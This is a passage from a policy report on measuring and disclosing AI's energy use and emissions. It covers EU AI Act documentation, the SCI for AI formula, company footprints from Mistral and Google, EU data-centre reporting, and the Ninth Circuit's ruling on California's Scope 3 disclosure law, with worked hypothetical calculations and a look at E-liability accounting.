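Legal scholars had identified most of these gaps before the code existed. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to cover inference without amending the Act, which already requires providers to give downstream companies the technical information needed to build a model into their products. The paper argued that this information could include the computing resources needed for each inference. Companies that deploy the model would then disclose how many inferences they run, for instance as a monthly total, and multiplying that number by the resources per inference would give the model's consumption in use. The paper conceded that courts and regulators might not accept this reading, so it also asked the Commission to add inference to Annex XI through a delegated act.

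The group cited research on BLOOM and related models to explain why inference matters. In that research, the energy used for inference equalled the energy used for training after 200 to 500 million inferences, depending on the model's size. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion requests a day, according to an estimate quoted in the 2026 survey, and would pass 500 million in less than five hours. Newer models take far more energy to train than BLOOM did, so their break-even points will differ, but a figure for training alone could still omit most of the energy a popular model uses.

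The 2024 paper also recommended measuring a model's electricity use by adding up the electricity supplied to all the servers that work on it. Measuring a whole data centre captures cooling and other overheads, but mixes the model's efficiency with the building's. Sensors on the chips miss the rest of the server, and estimates for individual virtual machines depend on too many assumptions. To include the overheads, the provider would multiply the server total by the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the site's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment. A training run that used 10,000 MWh at the servers would use 12,000 MWh in total in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, and 15,800 MWh at the 2023 global average of 1.58. Publishing the server total and the PUE separately would let readers distinguish the model's efficiency from the building's.

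Many data centres could not have done this when the paper appeared. In a 2023 industry survey that the group cited, 66% could track power at least for each rack, but only about a third could track it for each server and match the data to their equipment records. The group assumed that sites training the largest models already had the equipment, given the cost of their electricity. For smaller developers on rented machines, it pointed to a German law that requires data-centre operators to tell customers each year how much energy is attributable to them. Extending that duty to cloud providers across the EU would remove most of the need for the "N/A" entry.

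The 2026 survey goes further and calls for compulsory public disclosure. Under its proposals, providers would publish:

- the energy and water that each model uses for inference, including results on standard tests
- annual energy, water and emissions totals for each AI system, such as Gemini or Claude
- the number of queries, the spread of energy use between them, and the share answered from stored results
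- the regions where the computing takes place and the type of energy supply

The annual total would give readers one figure to compare, and the query data would help them judge whether it was plausible. The survey also proposes a rating of one to five stars, which customers would see before signing up. Companies may object that such figures would reveal trade secrets. Ebert and colleagues reply that a competitor could not infer a model's design from its energy use, which depends on too many undisclosed factors, including the model's architecture and how the servers group requests.

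### Adding the grid and the hardware

Even a public energy figure would not measure emissions, which depend partly on where the electricity is used. The Green Software Foundation estimates that using 1,000 MWh causes about 20 tonnes of emissions in Sweden, 350 in Germany and 700 in Poland. An energy figure also omits the emissions from making the hardware. The foundation cites estimates that embodied emissions make up from about 10% to more than 60% of a data centre's lifetime total.

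Its alternative is Software Carbon Intensity for AI (SCI for AI), which extends an international standard for software, ISO/IEC 21031:2024. The formula is:

SCI = ((E × I) + M) / R

E is the energy used, I is the carbon intensity of the local grid, M is the software's share of embodied emissions, and R is the functional unit, such as one token (a word or piece of a word) or one image. The embodied share is:

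M = total embodied emissions × (time reserved / expected lifespan) × (resources reserved / total resources)

Suppose a company runs a model on half of a server for a year. Making the server emitted 5 tonnes, and the server should last five years, so M is 5 × 1/5 × 1/2, or 0.5 tonnes. The company's half uses 40 MWh and produces ten billion tokens.

| Location | Electricity | Hardware | Total | Per 1,000 tokens | Hardware's share |
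|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.8 t | 0.5 t | 1.3 t | 0.13 g | 38% |
| Germany | 14 t | 0.5 t | 14.5 t | 1.45 g | 3% |
| Poland | 28 t | 0.5 t | 28.5 t | 2.85 g | 2% |

The energy figure would be 40 MWh in all three countries. Hardware hardly affects the score in Poland but makes up more than a third of it in Sweden, so leaving hardware out matters most for developers on clean grids.

The Scope 3 rules count all of a server's manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase, while the Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification spreads them over the server's life and assigns each user a share, whoever owns the server. Users also can't lower their SCI scores by buying carbon offsets.

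The standard sets separate boundaries for building and running models. Developers calculate a score for data preparation, training and testing, and can express it per floating-point operation, per training token or per parameter (one of the model's weights). Companies that run models use units such as a token, an image, a second of video or a task completed by an AI agent.

The choice of unit can hide large differences. Ebert and colleagues report that reasoning models produce 300 to 800 times as many tokens as their non-reasoning equivalents. Two models could have the same score per token even if one emitted hundreds of times as much per answer. The insurer would learn more from a score per summarised file. The developers' units have a similar weakness. Doubling the length of a training run on the same machines would double the emissions but leave the score per operation unchanged. A law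 based on SCI would need to require disclosure of total emissions as well as the rate.

The foundation also acknowledges that few hardware manufacturers publish the data needed to calculate M, and that nobody has to check the scores independently. It accepts that regulators have reasons to prefer energy figures, which are simpler to measure and avoid disputes about which carbon intensity to use.

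### Mistral's and Google's figures

Two companies have already published footprints for their models or AI services. They are the only developers whose own results appear in the G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (29 May 2026), a list of efforts to measure AI's energy and resource use.

Mistral published a life-cycle analysis of its Mistral Large 2 model in July 2025, working with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. The analysis covered training and inference, and reported greenhouse gas emissions, water use and the depletion of raw materials. Mistral put emissions from training and 18 months of use at 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, and those from a 400-token response by its assistant at 1.14 grams, excluding the user's device. The company included hardware manufacturing but had to estimate the contribution of GPUs because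 it lacked reliable data from their makers.

Mistral did not publish separate totals for training and use, or the number of responses behind the 20,400-tonne total. At 1.14 grams per response, that total would correspond to about 18 billion responses if training caused none of it, or nine billion if training caused half. Readers can't tell which is closer, so they can't work out how much Mistral emitted to develop the model.

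Google's study, also from 2025, covered inference but not training. Google estimated that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.03 grams of CO2e. It measured its working servers, and included the processors and memory that support the accelerators, machines kept idle in reserve, and data-centre overheads such as cooling. Counting only the active accelerators would have given 0.10 Wh. The study left out users' devices and the networks that carry the prompts.

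Google's emissions figure is low partly because the company used a market-based method for electricity, which reflects its clean-energy purchases. On a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, the electricity alone would cause about 0.1 grams per prompt, three times the published total.

The median is also a poor measure of heavy use. If 90 prompts out of 100 use 0.24 Wh and the other 10 use 30 times as much, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is 0.94 Wh. Ebert and colleagues criticise both companies for withholding total usage and the characteristics of a representative prompt.

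Mistral's 1.14 grams is 38 times Google's 0.03 grams, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Mistral specified a response length and Google did not, and the two companies drew their boundaries differently. They have shown that a developer can calculate a footprint for a model or service when it wants to, but a customer couldn't use the results to choose between them.

Salesforce, a business software company, has added energy and carbon figures to the model cards, or fact sheets, for several of its AI models. According to Salesforce, customers can now choose between models with similar performance but very different footprints. Trellis, a sustainability news site, says Salesforce is the only business software company that publishes these figures on its model cards. Customers can read a model card when they are choosing a model, but they can't see the EU's form because it is confidential.

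### Emissions that belong to no model

Supporters of company-wide reporting object that a developer can keep a model's figure low by not assigning some work to any model, for instance by classing experiments as general research. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 5.7% of OpenAI's 2024 compute budget, while research and development took 64.5%. The EU's form has an entry for training energy but none for failed runs or abandoned models, so a provider could report only the final run.

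A low figure per query can also distract from a growing total. Google said in 2009 that an average search used 0.3 Wh, and its median Gemini prompt now uses 0.24 Wh. Over the same period, annual searches rose from about 792 billion to about five trillion, according to estimates collected by Ebert and colleagues. If every search now used as much energy as that prompt, energy per search would have fallen by a fifth, but total energy use would have risen about fivefold.

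Advocates of model-level figures can partly answer this objection by focusing on inference. A server handling customers' requests is running an identifiable model, so the developer has less room to assign the server's electricity elsewhere. AI Energy Score labels cover only inference. But developers also run models internally, for example to generate training data, and a label based on customers' requests would exclude this use.

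The better reply is to require both kinds of report. Ebert and colleagues want disclosure by organisation as well as by model. Suppose the developer in the earlier example published its 45,000-tonne total for development and assigned only the final run's 10,000 tonnes to the released model. Readers would see that 35,000 tonnes had not been assigned to any model and could ask what work produced them, even if the developer had no agreed rule for dividing them among its models.

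## The case for reporting by data centre

A developer that rents machines may never see the electricity readings needed to calculate its company total or a model's footprint. The data-centre operator has those readings, so supporters of reporting by data centre would legally require the operator to report a figure for each building.

A building is also easier to follow over time than a model or a tenant. A developer may replace a model within months and move its work to another cloud provider, but the building's address and grid connection stay the same. Ten annual reports from one site would show a trend even if the tenants had changed several times. The operator needs no rule for dividing experiments among models, because it reports all the electricity metered at the site.

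Site figures are also easy to add up. Under the scope rules, several companies report the same tonne of emissions, so the sum of their totals is too high. Each data centre has one electricity total, so adding the totals for every site in a state gives the electricity used by all its data centres.

People who live near a data centre have their own reasons to want figures for that site. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it is emitted, but a data centre also draws on the local grid and often on local water, and people nearby breathe the exhaust from its generators. Mary Nichols, a former chair of the California Air Resources Board, makes this argument in Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026), saying that people are starting to realise how little they know about data centres, including how much grid capacity they use. A technology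 company's worldwide total doesn't give residents the figures for their local site.

### Estimating emissions without operators' reports

A Harvard team had to work without emissions reports for individual data centres when it estimated the emissions of 403 US hyperscale sites, the largest class of data centre, for the year from May 2024 to April 2025. The study appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. Its senior author, the biostatistician Francesca Dominici, describes the work in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (2026).

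The United States has no authoritative public list of hyperscale data centres, so the team compiled its own and checked every site against satellite images. It then estimated each site's electricity use under a range of operating scenarios, because it couldn't observe how heavily each one was used. Finally, it used Environmental Protection Agency data to assign emissions to each site according to the mix of power plants on its regional grid.

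| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 68 | 82 | 99 |
| Share of US electricity | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Carbon dioxide (million tonnes) | 21 | 25.7 | 31 |
| Tonnes per MWh | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The last row, which is calculated from the other figures, is the same in every scenario. Almost all the published range therefore comes from uncertainty about how much electricity the data centres used, which their operators could resolve by reading the meters.

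A data centre's emissions depend heavily on its location. Per megawatt-hour, sites in Wyoming caused more than double the emissions of sites in Oregon. Virginia has 142 of the sites, which use about a quarter of the total electricity. Fossil fuels supplied about 54% of the electricity used by all the sites.

Dominici told the Associated Press that the emissions estimate was two to three times what earlier studies had found (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*). The last peer-reviewed estimate was 10.5 million tonnes, based on data from 2018. The industry grew a great deal in the six or seven years between the two periods, which probably explains much of the difference. A different list of buildings or a different method could also change the result, so the ratio may not reflect growth alone.

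Outside experts told the Associated Press that the conclusions were realistic and that modelling was reasonable given how little companies disclose. The climate journalist Emily Atkin thinks the study almost certainly undercounts by a large margin, since nobody knows how many hyperscale data centres the country has. The industry has also kept growing since April 2025. A regional average can be too high or too low for an individual site. For example, it would not reflect a data centre that ran on its own gas turbines, but an operator's report could.

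### What the EU requires from operators

The EU already collects much of the data that the Harvard team had to estimate. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 introduced a reporting requirement for data centres, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The requirement applies to sites whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. National governments may lower that threshold but not raise it, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the industry's European trade association.

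The threshold depends on the size of the data centre, so a training run by a small start-up, or by a Chinese or American developer, counts if it takes place in a large enough data centre in the EU. But a European developer that trains its models in Virginia adds nothing to the EU figures, although the AI Act would still require it to document the energy used.

Operators report once a year, separately for each location. The main entries are:

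| Subject | What the operator reports |
|---|---|
| Site | Name, owner, operator, location and floor area |
| Energy | Total consumption, consumption by computing equipment, and energy from backup generators |
| Renewable energy | Amounts from certificates, purchase contracts and on-site generation |
| Water | Total water and drinking water taken in |
| Cooling and heat | Types of refrigerant, temperature settings, and waste heat reused |
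| Computing | Server performance, storage capacity and data traffic |

The list includes neither carbon dioxide nor embodied emissions. Anyone who knows a site's energy use and location can estimate the carbon dioxide from its electricity. Embodied emissions are much harder to work out from the form, because server performance and floor area are poor indicators of the carbon emitted in making chips or concrete.

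The first reports were due on 15 September 2024, and later ones are due each year on 15 May. In the first round, operators could leave out even total energy consumption if they had a technical reason and explained it. Some parts of the industry had difficulty reporting data traffic. The Commission's public totals cover only the sites that reported, so an annual rise could mean that more operators complied, rather than that data centres used more energy.

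### Confidential reports and public labels

The Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make operators publish this information, except where the law protects trade secrets or confidentiality. The 2024 regulation applies that exception to everything that individual data centres submit to the EU database, treating it all as commercially sensitive. The Commission and national governments can see a site's figures, but the public sees only national and EU-wide results. Averages for a type or size of data centre are also withheld if the group has fewer than three sites.

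The public results include an EU-wide renewable energy share of 87%, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. This share counts renewable energy certificates, as a market-based emissions figure does, so a data centre on a coal-heavy grid could report 100%.

In September 2026 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports used the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information, to challenge the secrecy (Stanciuc, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*, 2026). In *Revealed*, the journalists Schmidt and Joyner (2026) published their own energy, water and emissions estimates for thousands of European data-centre projects.

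The Commission has moved partway towards public data on each site. On 21 September 2026 it adopted a rating scheme for individual data centres, subject to two months' scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. It expects the first labels in 2027 and plans a review by the end of 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

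In draft annexes, the European Commission (2026) proposes labels that name each data centre, its operator and its location, and grade it from A to G for energy and water efficiency. For water, an A requires at most 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, and a G means more than one litre. Under an earlier draft, the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), the EU database would generate the labels automatically from data that operators already submit, and the Commission would amend the confidentiality clause so that it could publish them. That draft also drops the data-traffic entries.

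The energy grade uses power usage effectiveness (PUE), which reflects a site's overheads but not its size. A data centre with 100 megawatts of computing and a PUE of 1.1 draws 110 megawatts. One with 10 megawatts of computing and a PUE of 1.5 draws 15 megawatts. The larger site would get the better grade while drawing more than seven times as much power, so the grade can't replace a published energy total.

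The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects to the scheme on other grounds. It complains in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) that data centres in Finland and southern Spain face the same criteria despite their different climates. It also warns that operators could improve their water grade by switching to cooling that uses more electricity. The climate objection is reasonable if the label is meant to show how well an operator runs its site. It is weaker if the label is meant to help customers decide where to place a workload, because cooling takes more energy in hot places.

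The Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). But support for binding rules is uncertain. In November, Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported on a leaked EU draft that would impose no new environmental commitments on the industry.

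### US states and the Antalya pledge

US states have been active in regulating data centres' energy use, but not at the level of individual models, according to Ebert and colleagues. Texas's Senate Bill 6 of 2025 requires large electricity users seeking a grid connection to tell their utility about their backup generators and about competing requests elsewhere in the state. The law helps utilities plan the grid, but does not give the public each data centre's annual emissions. California's SB 253 does produce public emissions figures, but for whole companies.

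At COP31, the UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, the Turkish hosts and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched the voluntary Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge for companies and countries on 16 November 2026. Borenstein and McDermott report that the pledge calls for clean power, efficient use of energy and water, and the reuse or recycling of hardware. It also calls for the environmental impacts of data centres to be assessed and shared. A signatory could share a company-wide total or figures for every building, and these would differ greatly in their usefulness to a local resident or a researcher.

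### What a building's total leaves out

Even a complete public register of data centres would not reveal AI's emissions. Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who is trying to estimate those emissions indirectly, told Marketplace that most or all technology companies' environmental reports have no line item for AI. Even within a single data centre, researchers can't always tell AI computing from video streaming. The Harvard estimate has the same limit because it covers all activity at the 403 sites.

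Suppose a data centre uses 200,000 MWh in each of two years:

| Use | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI models | 120,000 MWh | 20,000 MWh |
| Inference | 20,000 MWh | 140,000 MWh |
| Video streaming and storage | 60,000 MWh | 40,000 MWh |
| Site total | 200,000 MWh | 200,000 MWh |

The operator would report the same energy use both times, even though AI's share rose from 70% to 80% and most of the AI work changed from development to inference. A second tenant could also have taken over half the building without affecting the total.

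Ebert and colleagues also argue that a data centre running simple searches could report the same emissions as one running reasoning models, even though their emissions per query are very different. A developer's work may also be spread over many buildings in several countries. Without a breakdown by tenant, even a reader with every building's report couldn't add up that developer's emissions.

Emissions from chip factories are missing as well, which can make replacing hardware look better than it is. Suppose a German site replaces 20,000 accelerators with more efficient ones, and making each new one emitted a tonne. If the new chips save 10,000 MWh a year, the site's electricity emissions fall by about 3,500 tonnes a year at the Green Software Foundation's rate for Germany. It would take almost six years of savings to make up for the 20,000 tonnes emitted in manufacturing, but the site's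 reports would show only the savings.

### Using meter readings in other reports

Site-level reporting could be most useful to AI disclosure as a source of data for the other two approaches. Suppose the computing equipment in a German data centre uses 80,000 MWh a year and the whole site uses 96,000 MWh, giving a PUE of 1.2. Meters on one developer's racks record 30,000 MWh. Including its share of the overheads, the developer's consumption is:

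30,000 × 1.2 = 36,000 MWh

At 0.35 tonnes per MWh, the developer's 36,000 MWh comes to 12,600 tonnes of emissions. The developer could report this in its company inventory, under the scope that the lease rules require. If its own records showed that two-thirds of the energy went into developing one model, it could assign 8,400 tonnes to that model. The tenants' shares, plus any computing the operator did for itself, should add up to 96,000 MWh, so a gap would mean that some electricity had not been claimed.

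The EU regulation does not require this breakdown. Operators measure the computing equipment's energy use for the whole building, usually at the backup power systems that feed the servers. Where customers install their own servers, the operator may collect data from those customers through an anonymous reporting system, but the regulation doesn't require the operator to give each customer a meter reading. A disclosure law for AI developers could fill that gap by extending to other countries Germany's duty to inform customers, and by requiring cloud providers to pass the readings to the developers that rent their machines.

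## The case against compulsory supply-chain reporting

Whether a law requires reports by company, by model or by data centre, it can make one firm publish figures about another firm's emissions. A developer's inventory includes its cloud provider's electricity, and a model's footprint can include a chip factory. Most critics accept voluntary estimates of these emissions but object to governments requiring them. US business groups argue that compulsory reporting violates freedom of speech. Some accounting scholars argue that the Scope 3 method counts the same emissions at more than one company and measures too few emissions. Other critics doubt that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions at all.

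### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The free-speech argument has had the most success so far. In 2024 the US Chamber of Commerce and other groups, including the American Farm Bureau Federation and California business associations, sued to block SB 253 and a companion law, SB 261, which requires companies to report their climate-related financial risks. Besides the free-speech claim, the groups argued that the laws conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened trade between states. Opponents said the laws would impose massive costs on businesses (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026).

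Judge Otis Wright of the federal district court in Los Angeles refused in August 2025 to block SB 253 or SB 261 while the case continued. He had already dismissed the claims about the Clean Air Act and the laws' reach beyond California. He considered SB 253's emissions disclosures "purely factual and uncontroversial", according to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*.

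The groups appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. They argued that investor "curiosity" did not justify compelled speech and that no evidence showed the laws would meaningfully reduce emissions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). Three judges heard the appeal in January 2026 and decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on 9 November. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority, and Judge Mark Bennett agreed with part of the outcome and dissented from the rest.

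The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. But courts allow more regulation of commercial speech, such as advertising, than of other speech. California and the Chamber therefore argued over whether the laws regulated commercial speech and required only uncontroversial facts, as King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) describes. The answer determines which of these tests a disclosure law must pass:

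| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer*, from a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The rule reasonably relates to a legitimate interest and isn't unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other rules on commercial speech | The interest is substantial, and the rule directly advances it without going much further than necessary |
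| Strict scrutiny | Most other rules that compel speech with a particular content | The interest is compelling, and the rule is narrowly tailored to it |

The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations and bear on investment. According to WilmerHale, it compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal a risk of lower returns. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied. It accepted that California had a substantial interest in giving investors accurate data and in reducing emissions. California also said it wanted to prevent misleading environmental claims, but the majority found no proof that companies discussing climate change routinely mislead the public.

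The majority did not regard Scope 3 reports as commercial speech because they concern "diffuse third-party conduct", which it considered too loosely tied to the reporting company's own operations and capital transactions. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the reporting requirement failed.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a company can get Scope 3 data by asking its suppliers or by using industry averages, and the majority found neither method accurate enough to justify compulsory reporting. In the majority's view, California could instead encourage voluntary reporting or produce its own estimates. The majority also thought that a company's Scope 3 emissions affected its financial risks too remotely to matter to investors, and that California had offered no relevant evidence that reporting them would reduce emissions.

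The choice of test made a large difference. Intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to choose the least burdensome way of reaching its goal, whereas under strict scrutiny a less burdensome alternative can defeat the law. The majority also rejected the business groups' argument that California should produce its own estimates of Scope 1 and 2 emissions.

### What the courts have yet to decide

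The ruling is preliminary. The appeals court decided only which claims were likely to succeed, so both sides can still present evidence on Scope 3 at trial.

Before that, the district court must decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning that the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If it isn't, California will probably lose the Scope 1 and 2 requirements too. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimate that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies, none of which would then have to report under it. California courts generally ask whether the remaining text makes sense and works without the invalid part, and whether the legislature would have passed it alone. SB 253 scheduled Scope 1 and 2 reports a year before Scope 3 reports, which suggests they can work separately. The business groups could answer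 that legislators wanted figures for the whole supply chain and would not have passed the law without them.

Either side had until about 23 November to ask a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal. No such petition appears in news coverage up to early December. The Supreme Court could also take the case.

The First Amendment does not bind other countries, so the ruling does not affect the EU's company reports or the energy documentation the AI Act requires.

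### Replies to the court's reasoning

The majority separated a company's own operations from the conduct of third parties. Supporters of Scope 3 reporting can reply that Scope 2 already covers third parties' conduct. Scope 2 emissions come from power stations that somebody else owns, which is why the GHG Protocol calls them indirect. The reporting company is connected to them because it uses the electricity.

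A developer that rents accelerators has a similar connection to the electricity they use. Suppose a rack of servers uses 1,000 MWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, for a total of 400 tonnes. Those emissions belong in Scope 2 if the developer leases the rack and the lease brings it inside the developer's boundary, but in Scope 3 if the developer buys the same rack's computing as a cloud service. Under the majority's reasoning, California could probably compel the developer to publish the figure in the first case but not in the second.

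The majority's point about investors is also weaker for AI than for many industries. Two developers might each cause 900,000 tonnes of emissions a year through computing. If one owns its data centres, it reports nearly all of this in Scope 2, while the other, which rents, reports almost nothing without Scope 3. An investor would see very different figures even though both businesses depend on the price of electricity, since a cloud provider can pass higher energy costs on to its tenants. Critics could respond that the renter's accounts already show what it spends on computing, which is a better guide to this risk than its emissions.

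The alternatives that the majority preferred also have limits. The California Air Resources Board estimates that about half of the companies covered by SB 253 do not voluntarily disclose any Scope 3 emissions. Government estimates can also be imprecise, as the Harvard team's wide range for data centres' electricity use suggests. But this is a better argument for making data-centre operators report their own electricity use, which the ruling allows, than for making their tenants report it.

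California has fewer options for addressing emissions from chipmaking. Many of the factories that make advanced chips are in Taiwan and South Korea, and SB 253 covers only US-based companies. Requiring American buyers to report the emissions from their purchases is one of the few ways a state can address those factories' emissions, but this would probably not be allowed under the court's reasoning.

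### Which AI disclosures the ruling puts at risk

No court has decided a case on emissions disclosures specific to AI, but the ruling gives some indication of how courts might treat them. In the table, the outcome depends mostly on whether a company would report on its own operations or someone else's.

| Disclosure | Who would report | Closest part of the ruling | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
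| Metered training electricity at the developer's own site | Developer | Scopes 1 and 2 | Survives |
| A data centre's total electricity | Landlord | Scopes 1 and 2 | Survives |
| Electricity behind a cloud service | Developer | Scope 3 | Fails |
| A chip factory's emissions | Chip maker | Scopes 1 and 2 | Survives |
| Emissions from making the chips it uses | Developer | Scope 3 | Fails |
| Other people's future use of its open weights | Developer | Scope 3 and SB 261 | Fails |

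A legislature could obtain much of the data about US data centres by requiring each operator to report its own meter readings. The readings would not show which developer used the electricity. If the law also required operators to name their tenants and attribute a share of the electricity to each, the operators could object that they were reporting on their customers' activities. The state could answer that the electricity ran through the operators' own equipment.

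The majority rejected SB 261 partly because the law required predictions about uncertain future conditions, which the majority distinguished from factual reports of past emissions. A developer that estimated how much electricity strangers would use to run its open-weight model over several years would face objections to the disclosure both as a prediction and as a statement about third parties.

The ruling is less helpful on labels for individual models. A label showing the measured energy per answer would describe a product the developer sells, and customers would see it when deciding whether to buy. Such a label is closer to ordinary commercial speech than an annual report on suppliers is.

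xAI's separate appeal over AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, may clarify the point. A district court refused to block the law, and California has urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A win for California would make it easier to defend an energy label based on the developer's own measurements, but a label that covered chip manufacturing would still include a supplier's emissions.

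### When double counting matters

The accounting critics start with the fact that Scope 3, by design, counts the same emissions more than once. In the coal supply chain described earlier, four companies together emitted 105 tonnes but reported 420. This repetition is harmless to a reader who follows one company from year to year, but it causes problems in other uses.

Suppose a cloud provider's servers cause 900,000 tonnes of emissions. Developer A rents two-thirds of them and developer B rents the rest.

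| Company | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | 900,000 t | |
| Developer A | | 600,000 t |
| Developer B | | 300,000 t |

A legislator who added up the three companies' reports to find the AI industry's emissions would get 1.8 million tonnes, twice the true figure. Counting only Scopes 1 and 2 would give the right total, but both developers' emissions would appear only as part of the provider's.

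Double counting also affects claims about progress. If the provider switched to cleaner power and its emissions fell by 300,000 tonnes, the developers could report cuts of 200,000 and 100,000 tonnes, bringing the three companies' combined reported cuts to 600,000 tonnes. Each report would be accurate, but the companies would mislead the public if each advertised its cut as its own achievement.

Double counting is a more serious problem when companies must pay for their emissions. A tax on every tonne in every inventory would charge the provider and its tenants for the same emissions, and companies with long supply chains would pay most often. Double counting is tolerable under a disclosure law because nobody is charged, but lawmakers who later wanted to add a fee or a cap would need a different set of figures.

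Cross-ownership can lead a company to count the same tonne twice in one inventory, which the GHG Protocol forbids. If the cloud provider owned 25% of developer A, the draft rules on investments would require it to report a quarter of A's Scope 3 emissions, or 150,000 tonnes. But those emissions come from the provider's own servers and are already in its Scope 2, so it would have to leave them out of its investment emissions. An auditor could check this only if the developer's report listed emissions by cloud provider.

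### E-liability accounting

Robert Kaplan of Harvard Business School and Karthik Ramanna of the University of Oxford proposed a way to avoid the repetition in *Accounting for Climate Change*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2021. Their system, E-liability accounting, treats emissions much as cost accounting treats costs. A company records the emissions attached to everything it buys, adds those from its own operations, divides the total among its products and passes each product's share to the buyer. Its account for a year would be:

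closing balance = opening balance + emissions acquired with purchases + own emissions − emissions passed to customers

Electricity needs no separate scope, because the buyer records its emissions as it would those of any other purchase. Each kilogram of emissions is on only one company's books at a time.

A hypothetical accelerator shows how this would work. A materials supplier emits 60 kg of CO2e making the wafer and chemicals for one chip. The chip factory buys these, uses electricity that accounts for another 240 kg, and emits 100 kg itself from process gases. It sells the chip to the server maker with a recorded total of 400 kg. The server maker adds memory and other parts that account for 550 kg, emits 50 kg in assembly, and sells the finished machine to a cloud provider with a recorded total of one tonne.

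The provider expects the machine to last five years, so it passes on 200 kg of manufacturing emissions a year. Running the machine takes 10 MWh a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, which adds 4,000 kg.

| Company | Acquired | Own emissions | Passed on | Still on its books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials supplier | 0 kg | 60 kg | 60 kg | 0 kg |
| Chip factory | 300 kg | 100 kg | 400 kg | 0 kg |
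| Server maker | 950 kg | 50 kg | 1,000 kg | 0 kg |
| Cloud provider, first year | 5,000 kg | 0 kg | 4,200 kg | 800 kg |

A developer that rents the machine for three months of that year is assigned 1,050 kg of emissions, of which 50 kg came from manufacturing. It then has to divide this total among its models and, eventually, their users.

Under the current scope rules, the chip factory's 100 kg of process gas would appear in the factory's Scope 1 report and again in the Scope 3 reports of the server maker and the cloud provider. The developer might leave the gas out, because the rules do not clearly require it to count emissions from making a supplier's equipment. Under E-liability accounting, the developer would take on 5 kg of that gas with its rental and could not omit it by leaving out a reporting category.

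The system also gives suppliers a clearer reason to cut emissions. If the factory captured half of its process gas, the figure attached to each chip would fall from 400 kg to 350 kg, and buyers could see the difference. A buyer that estimated its Scope 3 emissions from spending or industry averages would report the same figure however clean the factory became.

An E-liability law may also have a constitutional advantage. It could require each seller to state the emissions attached to its own product at the point of sale, which looks more like commercial speech than a public report on distant suppliers does. The seller's figure would still include emissions from further up the chain, though, and a court could treat that part as speech about third parties.

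### The GHG Protocol's side

GHG Protocol's main answer is that counting the same emissions more than once is deliberate, because it keeps each tonne in the accounts of every company that could help to cut it. If each company instead passed its emissions to the next, a firm with great influence over the whole chain could show only a small remaining balance. Kaplan and Ramanna's system avoids part of this problem, because a company's account still shows its purchases after it has passed their emissions on.

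E-liability accounting has more trouble with emissions that occur after a sale. Suppose a chip designer develops an accelerator that adds 200 kg of emissions in manufacturing but uses 5 MWh less electricity a year, which saves two tonnes a year on the same grid. The designer's E-liability account would show only the extra 200 kg, while under the GHG Protocol its figure for the use of sold products would fall by ten tonnes over five years. Defenders of E-liability can reply that the cloud provider would see the saving in its own account and prefer the new chip. That incentive works when the buyer cares about its emissions or has to publish them.

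The same difference would change how open-weight models are treated. Under E-liability accounting, the developer would not have to forecast anyone else's electricity use, because each organisation that ran the model would take on the emissions from the electricity it bought. This would remove a speculative figure from the developer's report, but the report would also no longer show when one model needs far more electricity than another.

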